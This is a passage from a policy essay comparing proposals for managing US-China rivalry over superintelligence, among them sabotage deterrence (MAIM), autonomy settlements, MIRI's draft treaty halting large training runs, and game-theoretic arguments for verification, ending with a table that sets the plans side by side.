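MAIM lets a trailing state act alone against the leader while doing so can still make a difference. Each government keeps control of its own AI, and a leader that races ahead faces an immediate penalty. States already carry out cyberattacks on one another, so the first steps would not be new.

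Delaney guesses there is a 42% chance that China would both expect disempowerment and act on that fear. He puts the chance that the United States would then back down instead of escalating at 60%, which leaves about a 25% chance that sabotage slows AI development by at least six months in the way the plan intends. He expects China to escalate gradually, starting with cyberattacks, unattributed sabotage and perhaps assassinations of researchers, before it would consider missiles. This could show Washington where China's limits lay and leave time to negotiate.

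In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for RAND, the political scientist Mazarr doubts that MAIM's threat is believable. He argues that neither country can hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, and that neither has intelligence good enough to justify starting a war. Progress comes in small steps, so there is no obvious moment to strike, and a state that reached superintelligence before the attack could presumably prevent it. He also thinks the comparison with the Cold War is backwards. Deterrence worked then because neither side could strike first and escape retaliation, whereas MAIM keeps both sides permanently ready to strike first, based on evidence that each would probably misread. Delaney replies that a threat can still deter when its limits are vague, as when Russian pilots stray into NATO airspace without knowing exactly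 what would get them shot down.

Mazarr's alternative comes close to an autonomy settlement. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and would show restraint in using new capabilities so that neither seemed intent on subjugating the other. Each would watch the other's progress closely, keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind, and make its networks and infrastructure hard to cripple. He admits the two countries trust each other too little for the promises to work alone. His plan depends on superintelligence arriving gradually and unevenly, over years. If an intelligence explosion gave one side a large lead within months, the other side's investment would come too late to keep it from falling decisively behind.

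A war game about AI races, cited in *The Manhattan Trap*, provides evidence that a promise of autonomy might prevent sabotage. Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that players who fell behind regularly turned to direct military conflict. The researchers expect a real state in that position to feel justified in attacking if no treaty protects its autonomy after AI transforms the balance of power. The games suggest how officials might reason without a treaty, but they do not show that signing one would have stopped the attacks.

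Sabotage and an autonomy settlement could support each other for a while. The threat of sabotage would give China a way to obtain the settlement and punish an early breach, while the settlement would make China less eager to carry out the threat. The treaty could say which acts of sabotage were acceptable. For instance, it could allow a cyberattack on a particular training run after inspectors had been turned away, but not an attack on a power grid.

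The two plans conflict over how to design data centres. Delaney suggests that anyone who wants sabotage to remain possible should build data centres in remote places and avoid the strongest cybersecurity. The United States is unlikely to accept this, because weak security would also let thieves copy the models. For people who would rather see America race, Delaney's proposed measures include credible commitments not to crush China. But he finds it hard to imagine anything Washington could say or do beforehand that would bind it once it was dominant. If he is right, a threat of sabotage that works only until the United States is dominant may be worth more to Beijing than a promise meant to hold afterwards.

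### Agreeing not to build it

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI, published in November 2025, would remove the need for a promise by preventing anyone from becoming dominant. It would prohibit training runs that use more than 10^24 computing operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as much computation as the draft would allow. Governments would locate existing AI chips and move any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, into monitored facilities. Running at full speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach the monitoring threshold and about two years to reach the prohibited level.

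The draft's limits on research matter because algorithms improve quickly. If the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, after five years a training run at the legal limit could produce a model as good as one that takes more than 200 times as much computation today.

The United States and China would run the agreement through a council in which each has a veto. In an emergency, the head of its technical body could tighten a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both countries approved it. The parties would respond to a violator with diplomacy and sanctions first and could then disrupt its project, so this plan also allows sabotage, as a penalty for breaking agreed rules. Taiwan could take part without anyone settling its status. It is not a party to the NPT, but it lets international inspectors into its nuclear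 facilities under a three-way agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. An autonomy settlement could include Taiwan in the same way.

The main argument for a halt is the danger of losing control of AI. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would be unacceptable in any other field, and that developers are not on track to make superintelligence safe. A halt would also mean that neither China nor the United States had to trust the other as the dominant power. Scher and colleagues admit that the United States would give up its lead, that everyone would forgo useful AI systems, perhaps for decades, and that monitoring could help authoritarian governments. They reply to the last point that the present path might leave a handful of people in control of a superintelligence. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the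 nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

Katzke and Futerman reach a similar conclusion in *The Manhattan Trap* without taking a position on how likely loss of control is. They expect informed states to race only if others do, a situation game theorists call a trust dilemma. In their illustrative figures, both states get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and leaves the other with 0. A state should then hold back as long as it thinks the other is at least 11% likely to do the same. This is why they think verification could work even if it were far from perfect. The threshold depends on the payoff for racing alone, and would rise to 50% if that payoff were 9.

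They also give a reason to doubt autonomy settlements. A commitment works by changing what each side gains from defecting, and they think no realistic commitment can do this when a state's survival is at stake. Verification doesn't change those gains. It only makes cheating visible, so neither side can expect to race without the other responding. They add that inspectors are most likely to succeed when they can distinguish a technology's military use from its civilian use and the technology is not yet widespread in the economy. A ban on superintelligence projects might meet both conditions. An autonomy settlement would come close to the worst case for inspectors, because the leading state would be using the same dominant system in its hospitals, factories and armed forces.

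A settlement can still help a halt to hold. Suppose, adapting an example from Katzke and Futerman, that Washington sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it holds back. It considers these outcomes equally bad, so it builds. Now suppose that China has signed an autonomy settlement, that Washington sees a 60% chance that China would keep it, and that China would also have a 10% chance of losing control. A Chinese project would then have a 46% chance of ending badly, so holding back would carry a risk of about 9%, slightly less than building.

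But a settlement could also weaken support for a halt. Some officials will back a halt mainly because they fear foreign dominance, and a promise of autonomy might persuade them that losing the race would be tolerable. A government that wants both should present the settlement as protection in case the halt fails, not as permission to race. The halt would also end some day. Scher and colleagues suggest a development project under worldwide monitoring as one possible condition for lifting it, and other governments would then ask again what the project's owners had promised them.

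Tens of thousands of people signed a statement in late 2025 calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports building it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no government has the political will for their treaty, and propose building up to it in stages. Beijing may see less need for a treaty than they do. According to *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, from Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, AGI is less central to leading Chinese developers' thinking, and China treats AI as a means to economic growth. A government that does not expect a dominant system may be unwilling to give up much to prevent one or to be protected from one.

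### The plans side by side

| Plan | What a rival government receives | Who controls the system | When the parties must agree | If the leader defects | Who backs it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy settlement | Its territory, political system and values, often with a share of the gains | The leading state | While the winner is still uncertain | The rival can do little after dominance unless a joint mechanism still works | A few researchers, and no government in public |
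| Windfall Clause | Perhaps money for its people | An AI company | Before profits become enormous | Only courts in the company's own country can help | Some academics |
| Open global investment | Dividends and some votes | Companies under their own government's rules | At any time before the host restricts purchases | The host can freeze the shares | Bostrom |
| Access for non-proliferation | Use of the leader's models | The leading state | Before rivals build their own systems | Access ends, and the rival has no system of its own | People who take the NPT as a model |
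| China's capacity building | Training, infrastructure and open models | Mostly Chinese developers | At any time | New models stop, but downloaded ones still run | Beijing and many developing countries |
| Democratic coalition with assurances | Large benefits and a promise of sovereignty | Democracies with fixed, weighted votes | Before the first AGI, with final terms later | Other members may object | Forethought, tentatively |
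| Late American offer | Non-interference and peaceful benefits | The United States and its allies | Once American victory is clear | The rival can do nothing | Aschenbrenner |
| Coalition that contains autocracies | Membership if it rejects AI repression, otherwise no promise | The member states | While democracies still lead | Outsiders have no promise to invoke | Amodei, and American export policy in part |
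| Joint laboratory | The same models and about half the computing power | Both governments | Before either has a large lead | Each keeps the latest joint model | Goldstein and Salib |
| Single joint system | A weight for its values | The system itself, under agreed principles | Before either builds its own | The rival has no separate system to fall back on | A few commenters |
| Threatened sabotage | The means to slow the leader | Each state controls its own | No agreement needed | Rivals attack the project while they still can | Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang |
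| Agreement not to build | Freedom from any dominant rival | Nobody, until the halt ends | Before dangerous systems exist | Sanctions, then disruption of the project | Scher and colleagues, and many who signed the 2025 statement |
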